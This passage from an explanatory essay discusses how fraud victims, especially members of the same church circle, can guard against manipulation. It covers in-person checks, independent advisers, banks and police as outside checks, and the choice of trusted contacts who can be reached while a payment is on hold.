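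Meeting someone in person exposes a hijacked account or an imitated voice, and it gave Pouget time to hear Christine's story. But meeting in person doesn't help if the other person is sincerely deceived, as most of Christine's family were, or is the fraudster, as the Seattle pastor was. False claims can also spread from the internet into everyday conversation. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that only 36% of people in the UN telecommunications agency's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits the direct reach of online campaigns. But journalists, teachers and religious leaders are more likely to be online, and people who hear a claim from them may miss the signs that it was fake.

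Asking several sources helps a target most when they get their information in different ways. American regulators advise investors to check whether a seller is registered and to ask another broker, and neither check depends on what people at her church think. A second chatbot or a third friend from the same church adds much less. A target who asks many people may also stop when she hears the answer she wants. If each of five independent advisers wrongly approves 20% of frauds, there is a 67% chance that at least one will approve hers. She should decide beforehand which checks the investment must pass, and reject it if it fails any of them.

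The most useful outsider often has different interests from the target's circle. A bank that must reimburse victims loses money if the fraud succeeds, while a fellow investor may want new people to join. Police and banks can also find victims from payment records without hearing from a relative. In the first half of 2026, the Singapore Police Force and partner banks sent text messages to more than 9,180 people they had identified as victims. But outsiders often know less and arrive late, as the IMF did, and a manipulator can describe them as enemies, as Tilly did with Marchand. A bank worried about its own losses may also block genuine payments.

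A couple who belong to the same church can choose their trusted contacts with the risk in mind that a contact may also be manipulated. If one of them names a fellow member, the other could name a cousin or former colleague who has never met the pastor and has no money invested in anything the congregation recommends. The bank should keep a phone number supplied by the contact, who should live close enough to visit while a payment is on hold.
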